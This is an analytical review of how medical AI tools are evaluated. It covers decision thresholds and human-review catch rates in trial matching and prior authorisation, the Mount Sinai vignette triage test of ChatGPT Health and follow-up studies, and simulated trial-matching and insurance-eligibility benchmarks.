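Flagging nobody would again be more accurate than using the tool, at 98% against 85.2%. Accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm equally, so a developer who chooses the cut-off with the highest accuracy is in effect treating the two errors as equally harmful. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the journal version of Van Calster and colleagues' guidance, finds that accuracy and similar measures can also score a model with wrong probabilities above one with the right ones, unless the decision threshold is 50% or equal to the base rate.

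The same problem arises in trial screening. In *Translating evidence into practice*, the adapted TrialGPT classified 96.7% of 149 patients correctly. But only 11 of them were eligible, so rejecting everyone would have been 92.6% accurate. The software found nine of the 11, while the human screener found only four. With so few eligible patients, the 95% confidence interval for the software's sensitivity runs from 52% to 95%.

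Averages across studies can be even harder to interpret. The meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence in clinical trial participant recruitment and retention* gives a pooled accuracy of 0.95, sensitivity of 0.91 and specificity of 0.74 for patient screening. In any one group of patients, accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, so it can't be higher than both. The pooled figures must therefore come from different mixtures or weightings of studies, and they do not describe any actual tool. Precision ranged from 0.22 to 1.00.

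### Many criteria, one verdict

Small error rates on individual criteria add up over a whole trial. If a model judges each criterion correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it would get all 20 criteria in a trial right for about 36% of patients. Raising its accuracy to 97% would increase that to about 54%. The 97% is illustrative, but *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* cites a system that was 97.9% to 100% accurate on each of 13 criteria for a heart failure trial. Callies, Bodinier and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world validation of a multimodal LLM-powered pipeline*, cite a rise in the median number of criteria per trial from 31 in 2001–2005 to 49 in 2016–2020. With 49 criteria, the hypothetical model with 97% accuracy would get them all right for only 22% of patients.

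If a patient must pass every criterion, errors mostly harm eligible patients. Consider a hypothetical model that judges each of 20 criteria with 97% accuracy and makes errors independently. It accepts an eligible patient only if it gets all 20 criteria right, so it wrongly rejects 46% of them. It accepts a patient who fails exactly one criterion only if it misjudges that criterion and no other, which happens less than 2% of the time (0.03 × 0.97¹⁹).

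In practice, errors tend to cluster in the same patients. If the notes from a previous hospital are missing, a model may misjudge the cancer's stage, the past treatments and the genetic markers all at once. In the extreme case, where all the errors fell on the same 3% of patients, the model would be completely right for 97% of patients, instead of the 54% expected if errors were independent.

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) gives some evidence of shared causes of error. In its VERDICT system, a language model translates the criteria and the patient's record into logical statements, and a separate program works out the verdict. On 363 pairings of an invented patient with a trial, VERDICT disagreed with the reference answer 59 times. In 31 of those cases, they disagreed because the record did not mention a fact and they treated the gap differently.

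Many errors also leave the verdict unchanged. If a trial accepts only stage IV cancer and the patient has stage II, the patient is ineligible even if the tool misreads a kidney test. For each verdict, VERDICT lists the "pivotal conditions", the smallest set of changes that would reverse it. An audit found that the language model had translated 94.3% of criteria completely correctly. At that rate, if errors were independent, 69% of translations of a 20-criterion trial would contain at least one mistake. But translation errors affected only 10 of the 363 verdicts, or 2.8%.

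Requiring patients to pass every criterion is thus a poor rule for combining judgements, but a better one is hard to find. Morrison, Sushil and Young (2025) concluded in *A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines using large language models* that strict matching often excludes patients who may still be eligible. They cite one study that got better results by giving important criteria more weight. Callies and colleagues reached 87% accuracy on single criteria in the records of 485 real patients. They then tried to judge each patient's overall eligibility by the number or percentage of failed criteria, but found no version of this rule that acceptably balanced missed patients against false matches. In more than 80% of the apparent errors on single criteria, the tool would have excluded the patient. Callies and colleagues suspect that staff were reluctant to rule anyone out without checking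 further, which would mean that staff considered losing a patient worse than making an unnecessary check.

### What human review lets through

The usual safeguard is a person who checks the tool's output, and its value depends on how many errors that person catches. In a hypothetical case where a tool proposes 1,000 wrongful denials of treatment, 200 reach patients if reviewers catch 80% of them, but 700 do if reviewers rush and catch only 30%.

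A tool that makes fewer errors can still lead to more wrongful denials if reviewers trust it more. If the old version proposes 1,000 wrongful denials and reviewers catch 80%, 200 reach patients. If a new version proposes only 500 but reviewers catch 30%, 350 reach patients. At that lower catch rate, the new version would have to propose 71% fewer wrongful denials than the old one to keep the number reaching patients at 200. Appeals would correct few of these. If patients appealed wrongful denials at the 11.5% rate that KFF found for all Medicare Advantage denials, and won every time, 177 of the 200 would stand. About 620 would stand of the 700 that would reach patients if reviewers caught only 30% of the old version's errors.

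A reviewer who reads only the tool's explanation could plausibly catch about 30% of its errors. Callies and colleagues cite a trial-matching study in which the model gave coherent explanations for 97% of its correct decisions and 75% of its incorrect ones. A reviewer who objected only to incoherent explanations would catch a quarter of the errors.

The explanation a matcher gives may not be the real reason for its decision. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* tested this by editing the records of patients whom ordinary language-model matchers had rejected, so that the stated reasons no longer applied. Even the best matcher then changed its verdict in only 65% of cases. Some of the failures may be due to faulty edits, since a clinician who checked a sample judged only about 80% of them valid.

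Reviewers who see the same incomplete file as the tool may make the same mistakes, so an insurer that tests them with obvious, planted errors would overestimate how many real errors they catch.

### Whose costs count

The formula does not determine who should set the costs. In prior authorisation, p is the probability that the treatment is necessary, and the insurer approves a request when p is above the threshold. Suppose an insurer considers a wrongful denial as bad as a wrongful approval, a hospital considers it five times as bad, and the patient ten times. If a request has a 30% chance of being necessary, the hospital and the patient would approve it and the insurer would not. At 12%, only the patient would. They can all accept the same evidence and still disagree about whether the tool is safe. A contractor that earns more when it prevents spending, as in Medicare's WISeR programme,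 has a reason to set the threshold even higher.

Yamin and colleagues argue that no cost ratio for triage is right for everyone, and that a crowded city emergency department, a remote clinic and an anxious parent at midnight may reasonably choose different ones. A hospital has to consider that each false alarm may delay someone else's care, a harm that a single patient can ignore. To account for differences between patients, Djulbegovic and colleagues add to the formula a weight for how bad a patient considers the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease. For a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause bleeding, a patient who considers a bleed twice as bad as a clot has double the threshold of one who considers them equally bad. Yamin and colleagues recommend that evaluators report a model's results across a range of cost ratios, and that users state their own ratio before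 the model gives advice.

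## Triage tests on written patient cases

A vignette is a short written patient case used as a test question. Because the patient is invented, researchers can give a model the same case repeatedly, change one detail at a time, and decide the right answer in advance. They also choose which emergencies to include, how the model has to reply, and how to score the reply. Those choices greatly affected the result of the best-known test of this kind.

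### ChatGPT Health in January 2026

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of its chatbot that answers personal health questions. A team at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it two days later. Their paper, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature Medicine* that February.

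The team wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, ranging from a sore throat to an asthma attack. Each scenario had one version with only symptoms and medical history, and another that added measurements such as vital signs and blood results. The team gave the chatbot 16 variants of each of these 60 vignettes, changing the patient's race (Black or White), gender, whether the patient faced a barrier to getting care, such as having no insurance, and whether family or friends played down the symptoms. This produced 960 responses.

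The chatbot had to give an explanation of up to 150 words, a confidence from 0 to 100%, and one of four letters: A (monitor at home), B (see a doctor in the next few weeks), C (see a doctor within 24–48 hours) or D (go to the emergency department now). It had to rely only on the message and choose a letter even if it would normally have asked a question first.

Three physicians independently used published guidelines to decide the right level for each vignette, and agreed closely (kappa 0.90). They accepted a single answer for half of the vignettes and either of two neighbouring levels, usually C or D, for the other half, the "edge cases". On the cases with a single right answer, the chatbot did best in the middle of the scale.

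| Right answer | Vignettes | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: home | 8 | 128 | 35% | (impossible) | 65% |
| B: within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| C: 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| D: emergency department | 4 | 64 | 48% | 52% | (impossible) |

Some news coverage distorted the 52% figure. Pulse Today's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds* told British doctors that the tool had suggested "staying home or booking a routine appointment" to some people who needed hospital immediately. In fact, all 33 under-triaged emergency responses were C, which is not advice to stay at home but is still bad advice for someone who may stop breathing.

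The chatbot's false alarms in mild cases got less attention. In a scenario about a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding, which the physicians considered safe to monitor at home, it recommended more urgent care in 31 of 32 responses. Including measurements cut over-triage across all four home-monitoring scenarios from 95% to 34%.

### Two conditions behind the headline

The 64 emergency responses came from four vignettes, and the four vignettes came from two scenarios.

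One patient was 36 and had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with measurements, blood oxygen was 93–94% and carbon dioxide in the blood was slightly raised. The team took the raised carbon dioxide, together with the other readings, as a sign of impending respiratory failure. The chatbot chose C in 28 of 32 responses across the two versions. In its explanations, it mentioned warning signs and then offered reassurance, typically that the patient could still speak in full sentences.

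The other patient was 23, with type 1 diabetes and early diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. The chatbot chose C in five of the 16 responses to case descriptions that included test results, and in none of the 16 based on symptoms alone. In the under-triage responses that the paper reproduces, it named the condition or warned that it could worsen, but cited stable vital signs or the patient's ability to sip fluids as reassuring.

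The 64 responses are not independent, because the 16 variants of each vignette describe the same illness in nearly the same words. If they had come from 64 unrelated patients, the 95% confidence interval around 52% would be about 40% to 63%. The rate was 88% (28 of 32) for the asthma scenario and 16% (5 of 32) for the ketoacidosis scenario. Adding more variants of these two cases would narrow the calculated interval but would not show how the chatbot handles other conditions. An anonymous reviewer for the journal made the same argument about the whole study, saying that most of the variations had little effect on the answers, so the team had not really tested the chatbot 960 times.

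The same reviewer had earlier objected to the small number of emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues responded by testing the chatbot on four textbook emergencies on 27 January: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. It sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses, though OpenAI may have updated it since the first round. Adding these responses would lower the under-triage rate to 17% (33 of 192).

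Ramaswamy and colleagues infer that the chatbot recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger depends on how an illness is developing. The asthma case fits this pattern well. The evidence for a general rule is thin, because they tested only two emergencies of the second kind and the chatbot handled one of them correctly 84% of the time.

### When someone plays down the symptoms

The paper's other widely quoted figure is an odds ratio of 11.7 for the effect of a remark from family or friends that minimised the symptoms. It applies only to the edge cases. The chatbot's recommendation differed from its baseline answer in 8 of 240 responses without the remark and 32 of 240 with it.

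Shifts were therefore four times as frequent with the remark (13.3% against 3.3%). The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the raw counts give an odds ratio of about 4.5. The published odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6) comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between cases, and it does not mean that shifts were 12 times as common.

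Only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, the direction one would expect. Three of the 480 edge-case responses fell below the lowest level that the physicians considered safe. In the clear cases that needed C or D, under-triage was slightly less common with the remark (15 of 112 responses) than without it (20 of 112), a difference that chance could explain. The remark made the chatbot's advice less stable in borderline cases, but these results show little sign that it made the advice dangerous.

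Race and gender had no statistically significant effect, but the estimate for race is too imprecise to be reassuring. The odds ratio for under-triage of Black patients has an interval of 0.5 to 7.5.

### The crisis banner

The team also checked whether ChatGPT Health displayed a banner for the US suicide and crisis line when a user described suicidal thoughts. Across seven scenarios, the banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses. For one patient who had thought of a method, it always appeared when the message contained only symptoms and history, but never when the message also included normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on whether such a patient needs help.

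In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the senior author, Girish Nadkarni, described the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk". The alert banner appeared in 17% of responses for patients with active suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, 24% for those with active thoughts but no method, and 6% for the patient with passive thoughts. The first two figures each come from a single scenario. The banner was plainly unreliable, but there are too few cases to establish that it generally appeared more often for lower-risk patients.

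### OpenAI's response

According to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the research but said it did not reflect how people use the product. The spokesperson said that ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations in which it can ask follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people had access while the company worked on its safety and reliability.

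Ramaswamy and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same difference. Their vignettes were complete and well organised, so they expect ordinary users, who leave things out, to get worse advice. Both effects are plausible, and the study had no data on real use to show which is larger. OpenAI's objection is weaker for the asthma vignette with measurements, because the chatbot already had the carbon dioxide reading and still advised waiting.

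The version that the Mount Sinai team tested is no longer publicly accessible, so nobody outside OpenAI can now settle the matter by repeating the test. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026) reported that the company announced a successor, Health in ChatGPT, in July.

### The same cases in four formats

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the result depended on how the team had asked for an answer. They gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google only the basic variant of each of the 60 vignettes, with no remark from relatives and no barrier to care. They did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia, where they work.

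The researchers gave the models each case in four formats. The first was the original prompt, including its answer letters. The second kept the original wording but dropped the answering instructions, so the model replied in prose. For the third, a language model rewrote the case as a message that a patient might send, without adding or removing facts, and the model being tested replied in prose. The fourth used the same patient message but required a single-letter answer. A physician checked the rewritten messages, and the researchers replaced eight that had changed the urgency or content.

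| Case wording | Answer | Emergency under-triage | Accuracy on all 60 vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with original instructions | 17% | 82% |
| Original | Free text | 35% | 81% |
| Patient's message | Free text | 50% | 79% |
| Patient's message | Single letter | 21% | 84% |

Emergency under-triage tripled between the first format and the third, while overall accuracy fell by only three points. The emergency figures again come from just four vignettes, so changing the advice on one can shift the rate substantially.

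Two language models scored the free-text answers by assigning each a letter for its main recommendation. Every under-triaged emergency got a C, which means care "within 24–48 hours". The next more urgent level is "now", so same-day advice got the same score as advice to wait two days. The answers were usually more urgent than a C implies. For the ketoacidosis case without test results, the advice was to check glucose and ketones immediately, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. For the asthma case without measurements, the advice was to be seen within hours, at an urgent care clinic or an emergency department.

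Across all 60 vignettes, about 60% of the answers to patient messages made the urgency depend on information the model did not have, and 37% asked the patient a question. In a real conversation the patient could reply, but a single-message test treats the model's first answer as its final decision.

The models may have given different advice in different formats. They produced a new answer each time, so a model that had to pick a letter may have become more cautious. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate a change in the advice from a change in its score. They still attribute the under-triage rate to the measurement rather than to the models' ability, which their design cannot establish.

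Models can also score better in free text than when choosing from lettered options. In an earlier experiment with their own asthma case, Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran each of five models 25 times per format. Three models chose the letter for emergency care 0, 4 and 6 times, but each recommended emergency care in all 25 prose answers. The other two, both Claude models, were right every time in both formats. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers argued from this experiment that natural conversation "rescues" triage, but they withdrew the general claim after the larger study.

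#### Was the asthma patient an emergency?

Even with the original prompt, the six models sent the asthma patient without measurements to the emergency department in only 4 of 12 runs. The other eight runs were their only misses in that format. Either several companies' models share a weakness, or the reference answer is too strict. Fraile Navarro and colleagues favour the second explanation, because the physician who audited their scores did not think the patient had to go to an emergency department.

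One doctor, who is also an author of the study, holds this opinion, while three who worked from asthma guidelines disagree. The guidelines strongly support the three doctors when carbon dioxide is raised. They support them less clearly in the other version of the case, where the Mount Sinai team removed the measurements but kept the reference answer. The dispute matters a great deal because asthma accounts for 28 of ChatGPT Health's 33 misses.

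On the basic variants alone, ChatGPT Health missed one of four emergencies and scored 80% overall, close to the other models' 82%. But four emergencies are too few for a reliable comparison. For example, ChatGPT Health chose C in 15 of the 16 variants of the symptom-only asthma case, all but the basic one.

### Misjudging the danger or setting the bar too high

A chatbot can under-triage because it fails to detect danger, or because it detects the danger but has too high a threshold for recommending emergency care. Yamin and colleagues tried to distinguish these causes. They gave the Mount Sinai cases to six models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, and asked in separate queries for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and for a recommendation. They then used the threshold formula from the previous section to calculate how many times worse a miss would have to be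 than a false alarm to best explain each model's decisions.

All the models ranked emergencies above non-emergencies well, with AUROCs between 0.95 and 0.99, but their decisions about whom to send to hospital varied much more. By default, the other model families caught 94% to 100% of emergencies and sent 12% to 28% of non-emergencies to hospital. ChatGPT Health had caught 48% of emergencies and sent about 10% of non-emergencies. The models' default decisions favoured avoiding missed emergencies over avoiding unnecessary referrals, moderately in some models and strongly in others. This balance also changed with the level of reasoning effort, so a hospital that switches to a cheaper setting could change its triage policy without knowing it.

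Yamin and colleagues then added priorities to the prompt, for example that missing an emergency is five times as serious as an unnecessary referral. GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, then sent roughly 50% more of the emergencies to hospital, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. The instruction's effect varied between models. GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratios closely even with minimal reasoning. The Claude models shifted in the right direction, but less than the stated ratios required, and GPT-5-mini hardly changed with minimal reasoning.

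A badly placed threshold therefore explains only some of the missed emergencies. Lowering a threshold normally adds false alarms, so a model that catches many more emergencies without adding any was probably not making good use of its own estimates beforehand. ChatGPT Health also caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probability estimates would allow at the same rate of false alarms, and no choice of cost ratio can close that gap. Yamin and colleagues suggest that the product may not have applied a consistent set of priorities. OpenAI's undisclosed instructions or safeguards may also have contributed.

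The high AUROCs should also be treated with some caution. The 64 emergencies in this analysis are the same variants of asthma and ketoacidosis, and 384 edge-case responses were left out because either C or D was acceptable. To score well, a model mainly had to rate two serious illnesses as more urgent than conditions such as sore throats and changing moles. When Yamin and colleagues counted the borderline and textbook cases as emergencies, the AUROCs fell to between 0.88 and 0.94. The Mount Sinai team had also published its cases and reference answers months earlier, so newer models may have been trained on them.

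### Psychiatric emergencies

When chatbots erred in a test of psychiatric triage, they usually overestimated the urgency. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 vignettes, written with the help of a language model, that covered 28 combinations of illness and risk at four levels of urgency. Together, the chatbots missed 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), each time recommending assessment within 24–48 hours instead of immediately. Of their 786 errors, 763 were over-triage. They correctly rated only about 20% of the cases that needed assessment within a week, and four of the 15 chatbots got none of those 28 cases right.

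Weilnhammer and colleagues give the 5.5% a 95% confidence interval of 1.8% to 15.9%, which accounts for the repeated use of the same cases and chatbots. Treating the 415 responses as unrelated would have given an interval a third as wide, from about 4% to 8%. The headline figure for ChatGPT Health does not account for this kind of repetition.

The chatbots stated "high" confidence in 95.6% of all their ratings, including all 23 missed emergencies. At that rate, 23 ratings picked at random would all carry the label about 36% of the time. The label contains almost no information, and a hospital that sent only the less confident answers to a nurse would have caught none of the missed emergencies. ChatGPT Health's confidence percentages were little better. They averaged 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong, and within a given vignette they did not predict accuracy.

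When the chatbots under-triaged, they often recognised that a patient was deteriorating badly but chose the less urgent level because there was no active suicidal intent or current violence. As in the asthma case, they seem to have given too much weight to the absence of one well-known danger sign.

Answer format mattered less here. The chatbots recommended immediate assessment for 96% of emergencies when prompted for a one-sentence recommendation without the four levels, and for 94% when the prompt included the levels.

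The reference answers are less firm than those for ChatGPT Health. Fifty clinicians rated the vignettes, and pairs of them agreed 63% of the time (kappa 0.50), with less agreement at the middle levels, where the chatbots also did worst. Some of the apparent over-triage may therefore reflect ambiguous cases. The messages were also unusually thorough. A language model wrote them to include every relevant fact, at a median length of 564 words, which few people in a crisis would manage. (This study and the one by Yamin and colleagues both have authors at Microsoft, which makes a health assistant of its own.)

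Weilnhammer and colleagues also cite a test of OpenEvidence, an AI tool for medical questions, on the Mount Sinai cases. It under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies, and all of these errors were in cases without measurements.

### A score that hid 77 emergencies

Counting advice to seek care the same day as a miss may be too harsh for a patient who can check their ketones at home. In a benchmark for Nigerian primary care, however, more lenient scoring hid a serious failure.

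*IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026) tested three models on 200 invented cases of feverish illness, based on statistics from 1,200 real visits to 19 health centres. For each case, the models had to choose between treating the patient at the centre, referring them that day, and referring them immediately. The benchmark's original safety score counted an emergency as handled safely unless the model chose treatment at the centre, and all three models scored 100%.

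Gabriel and Olawuyi then counted only immediate referral as correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B still scored 100%, but Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, fell to 23% because it downgraded 77 of the 100 emergencies to same-day referral. The benchmark's emergencies include meningitis and sepsis, for which a delay of a few hours can be fatal.

The strict score also has a weakness, since software that refers everyone immediately would also get 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept only 52.5% of the mild cases at the health centre, against 95% for the small Llama model. Gabriel and Olawuyi therefore also compared the models by their total weighted errors, using three sets of weights. When unnecessary referrals were weighted heavily, the model that had downgraded 77 emergencies ranked best. When the weights put emergencies first, referring everyone immediately ranked above all three models. The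 weights are illustrative, and a health service would need to choose its own before using such a ranking.

The paper's conclusion that every model has at least one "failure mode" is unreliable because the summary table does not follow the paper's own definitions. For example, the table labels Llama 3.3 70B as systematically downgrading emergencies, although that model downgraded none. The counts are therefore more useful than the labels. Both authors work for Iyawo Health, a company that runs AI triage in Nigerian health centres.

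### From written cases to real rates

Estimating how often a chatbot misses emergencies in practice requires knowing which emergencies people bring to it. ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 52% of its responses about asthma and ketoacidosis and in none of those about textbook emergencies. If less obvious emergencies like asthma and ketoacidosis make up 10% of the emergencies users bring to it, the overall miss rate would be about 5%. If they make up half, it would be 26%. Whoever writes the test cases chooses this mix, and none of these studies reports what it is for real users.

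One of the journal's reviewers argued that people in a true emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than to consult a chatbot. Emergencies would then be rarer among chatbot users, and they might also be harder to triage, since someone who can see that a relative is having a stroke has less reason to ask a chatbot.

Real messages are also messier than vignettes. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested six smaller language models on 300 messages that people had sent to an online medical service, including 26 emergencies. The best model had a macro-F1 of 0.475, where 1 is perfect. Macro-F1 combines precision and sensitivity, and gives the four urgency levels equal weight. Larger models might do better, but the reference answers were also hard to settle. The two researchers changed 38% of the labels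 that a language model had drafted. Users introduce further errors. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji discusses the ChatGPT Health test alongside a study in which a model's accurate advice became much less accurate when members of the public supplied the information.

Vignettes are better suited to finding specific faults. If the physicians' judgement of the case is right, a tool that tells the same asthma patient to wait in 28 of 32 attempts has a repeatable problem, and its developer can rerun the case after every update. Because the illness stays fixed, vignettes can also isolate the effect of a relative's remark, a normal blood test or a demand for a single-letter answer, which would be very hard with real patients. For that purpose, 30 different emergencies with a few variants each would be more informative than two emergencies with 32 variants each. The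 results should show separately how many patients the tool sent home, told to come the same day, or told to wait longer.

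## Simulated trial-matching and prior-authorisation tasks

Researchers also use invented patients to test trial matching and prior authorisation. These tasks have more steps than choosing an urgency level, since a matcher checks a patient against dozens of criteria for each trial, and a request for payment passes between a clinic and an insurer. As in triage, the scores depend heavily on who decided the right answers. They also depend on what the model is expected to do when a case leaves out a fact.

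### The TREC collections

The best-known public test sets for trial matching come from the TREC competitions, which combine a copy of ClinicalTrials.gov with invented patients, 75 in 2021 and 50 in 2022. Assessors gave each patient-trial pair they judged one of three grades: eligible, excluded (the trial is relevant but the patient fails a criterion) or irrelevant. *TrialJev* (Ibrahim, Hamblin and Haibe-Kains, 2026) reports 3,939 eligible, 3,036 excluded and 28,419 irrelevant pairs for 2022.

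The patient notes have a median length of roughly 100 words, too short to mention most of the conditions that trials exclude. Assessors who graded a pair "eligible" must usually have assumed that an unmentioned condition was absent, and a model trained on their grades will learn to do the same. Some grades also look wrong. In 82 of the 3,939 pairs graded "eligible", the patient's age or sex does not meet the trial's criteria.

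### Finding trials and judging them

A matching system has to find candidate trials among thousands and then judge whether the patient qualifies. *SATIR* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool, SatIR, that uses formal logic, whereas most others compare the wording of notes and trials. A language model translates each trial's criteria into formal constraints, typically about 360 lines of code per trial, and maps the medical terms to a standard vocabulary. It then translates the patient's record in the same way, and a database query returns every trial whose constraints the patient could satisfy.

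The query finds every trial that fits the formulas, but it can miss a suitable trial if the language model writes a formula incorrectly. Zhou and colleagues examined 57 clear misses on an older test set and traced 27 of them to mistranslations of the patient's record or the trial.

They also compared SatIR with the original TrialGPT on all 50 TREC patients from 2022 and a subset of 2,658 trials. The table gives the share of suitable trials that each system found, with suitability judged first by the TREC assessors and then by another language model, GPT-5.

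| Trials sought | Average list length | SatIR, TREC grades | TrialGPT, TREC grades | SatIR, GPT-5 | TrialGPT, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the main complaint | 20 | 45% | 14% | 80% | 25% |
| Treat any of the patient's conditions | 46 | 48% | 26% | 85% | 34% |
| Relevant to any condition | 50 | 54% | 27% | 86% | 28% |

SatIR performs best under both sets of answers, which define a suitable trial differently, but it misses about half of the suitable trials under one and about a sixth under the other. Like the TREC assessors, GPT-5 judged only trials that the competing systems had retrieved. Two clinicians checked 27 of GPT-5's judgements, and one accepted 25 and the other 24. This supports GPT-5's judgements of the trials it saw but provides no evidence about the others.

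TrialJev is an open model, trained on the 2021 grades, that reads one patient and one trial and returns a probability of eligibility without writing any text. A hospital can run it on a single graphics processor, so patient records need not leave the building. On the 6,975 eligible or excluded pairs from 2022, its two largest versions were 81.0% and 81.8% accurate, compared with 56.5% for always answering "eligible". With only 50 patients, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way. When TrialJev ranked each patient's pairs, an average of 9.4 of the top ten were eligible, compared with 5.9 in random order. This is a good result, but the ranking was easier because Ibrahim and colleagues had removed all the irrelevant trials.

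They also tested Jev, a commercial model, which ranked the pairs about equally well (AUROC 0.882, against 0.885 and 0.888). At the default cut-off of 50%, Jev called too few pairs eligible and was 63.9% accurate. After an adjustment based on 15 patients from 2021, its accuracy rose to 81.3%. A hospital that tested Jev only at its default setting might have rejected it, even though it is about as good as TrialJev.

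### One patient and one missing fact

Suppose a woman has lung cancer, and a trial excludes anyone with chronic hepatitis B because the drug could reactivate the virus. Her note does not mention hepatitis. If the matching software assumes she does not have hepatitis B, the trial stays on her list, and a blood test during screening may later rule her out. If it assumes she does, the trial is removed and nobody learns that she might have qualified. If it records her status as unknown, the trial stays on the list with a note that she needs a test.

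SatIR first turns the exclusion into a requirement, "the patient does not have chronic hepatitis B", and finds nothing about it in her record. It then uses a language model to judge whether a doctor would have recorded the condition if she had it. A doctor would surely have recorded a past organ transplant, so SatIR would treat an unrecorded one as absent. Hepatitis B can go undiagnosed for years, so the model should judge the record inconclusive. SatIR then leaves the fact open and keeps the trial, because nothing in her record contradicts the requirement. It can also presume that a missing fact is true, which would be reasonable for something like the ability to swallow tablets. If it presumed that she had hepatitis B, it would rule out the trial.

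Zhou and colleagues apply the same test to vague diagnoses. A patient whose record says only "appendicitis" can still match a trial for acute appendicitis, but not one for ruptured appendicitis, because a doctor would have recorded a rupture.

Marking every missing fact as unknown would be safer, but a trial with 49 criteria might then produce dozens of queries per patient. SatIR's compromise relies on doctors recording relevant facts where the software can find them, but the Mayo Clinic search described earlier found no cognitive test scores for any of the patients screened for dementia trials. TrialJev has no "unknown" answer. A missing hepatitis result might lower its score, but a coordinator could not tell from the score which test to order.

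### When the test and the tool share their rules

*TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity in Phase I Oncology* (Kern, 2026) describes a system that screens patients with pancreatic cancer for a hypothetical trial. A language model extracts seven facts about each patient, such as age and liver test results, and fixed rules compare them with the trial's limits. If a fact is missing or unclear, the system labels the case "ambiguous" and emails the investigator to ask for it.

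TrialTriage classified all 90 test cases correctly, while five experienced reviewers averaged 96.7% on 30 of them. But the test was circular, because three language models wrote the two- or three-sentence cases from the same seven criteria that Kern used to build the rules. The models also supplied the answers, which Kern checked. If one of the criteria were medically wrong, the answer key would contain the same mistake and the system would still score 100%.

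The circularity also affects the comparison with people. One of the reviewers' five errors was to accept a patient whose fitness the note described in words, without the numerical score that the rules demanded. An investigator might well have made the same judgement, but the answer key counts it as wrong. (Two other errors were plain oversights, in which reviewers accepted a patient aged 83 when the limit was 80.)

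Kern also changed the software during testing. At first it disagreed with the answer key on more than half of one model's cases, because it recognised "pancreatic adenocarcinoma" but not "pancreatic cancer". Kern added the second term and ran the final evaluation on the same 90 cases. The repair was sensible, but a new hospital's notes will contain other synonyms that nobody has added. Kern tested the email step on only six cases, playing the role of the investigator. Kern says the results show that the software follows its rules, not how it would perform in a clinic.

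### Coverage rules with a fact left out

Insurers' rules raise the same problem of missing facts. Seo, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models*, gave six models the official South Korean rules for 74 drug treatments for gynaecological cancers. For each treatment, they wrote one case that met every condition, one that broke a condition and one that lacked a necessary fact. For example, the rules cover topotecan for recurrent cervical cancer only as a second-line treatment, so if the case does not state the line of treatment, the right answer is "undeterminable".

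The models recognised 93–99% of the eligible cases and 86–97% of the ineligible ones, but only 45–70% of the undeterminable ones. They labelled nearly all the rest eligible, although the prompt had defined all three answers. Telling them to check each condition step by step made no significant difference. In a prior-authorisation system, this error would lead to approvals without the required evidence, at the insurer's expense. It might not occur in a system whose instructions favour denial, which Seo and colleagues did not test.

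### Drafting the request

Clinics can use language models to write prior-authorisation requests. In *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, Awan and Raza (2026) asked three models to write letters for 45 invented patients in five specialties. They scored each letter out of 12 for qualities such as clinical accuracy, the argument for medical necessity and the record of earlier treatments. GPT-4o averaged 97.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 99.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 98.5%.

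The prompt did not include the insurer's criteria, so the models had to anticipate them. GPT-4o was weakest where the insurer required patients to try other treatments first. It fully addressed that requirement in 8 of 16 letters, compared with 15 for Claude and 14 for Gemini.

In a separate count, the models often left out six kinds of administrative content. The table shows the five elements that appeared least often.

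| Element | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing codes | 0 of 45 | 22 of 45 | 23 of 45 |
| How long the approval should last | 0 of 45 | 12 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| Where the treatment will take place | 0 of 45 | 12 of 45 | 7 of 45 |
| Follow-up plan | 3 of 45 | 12 of 45 | 4 of 45 |
| Cost argument | 9 of 45 | 17 of 45 | 13 of 45 |

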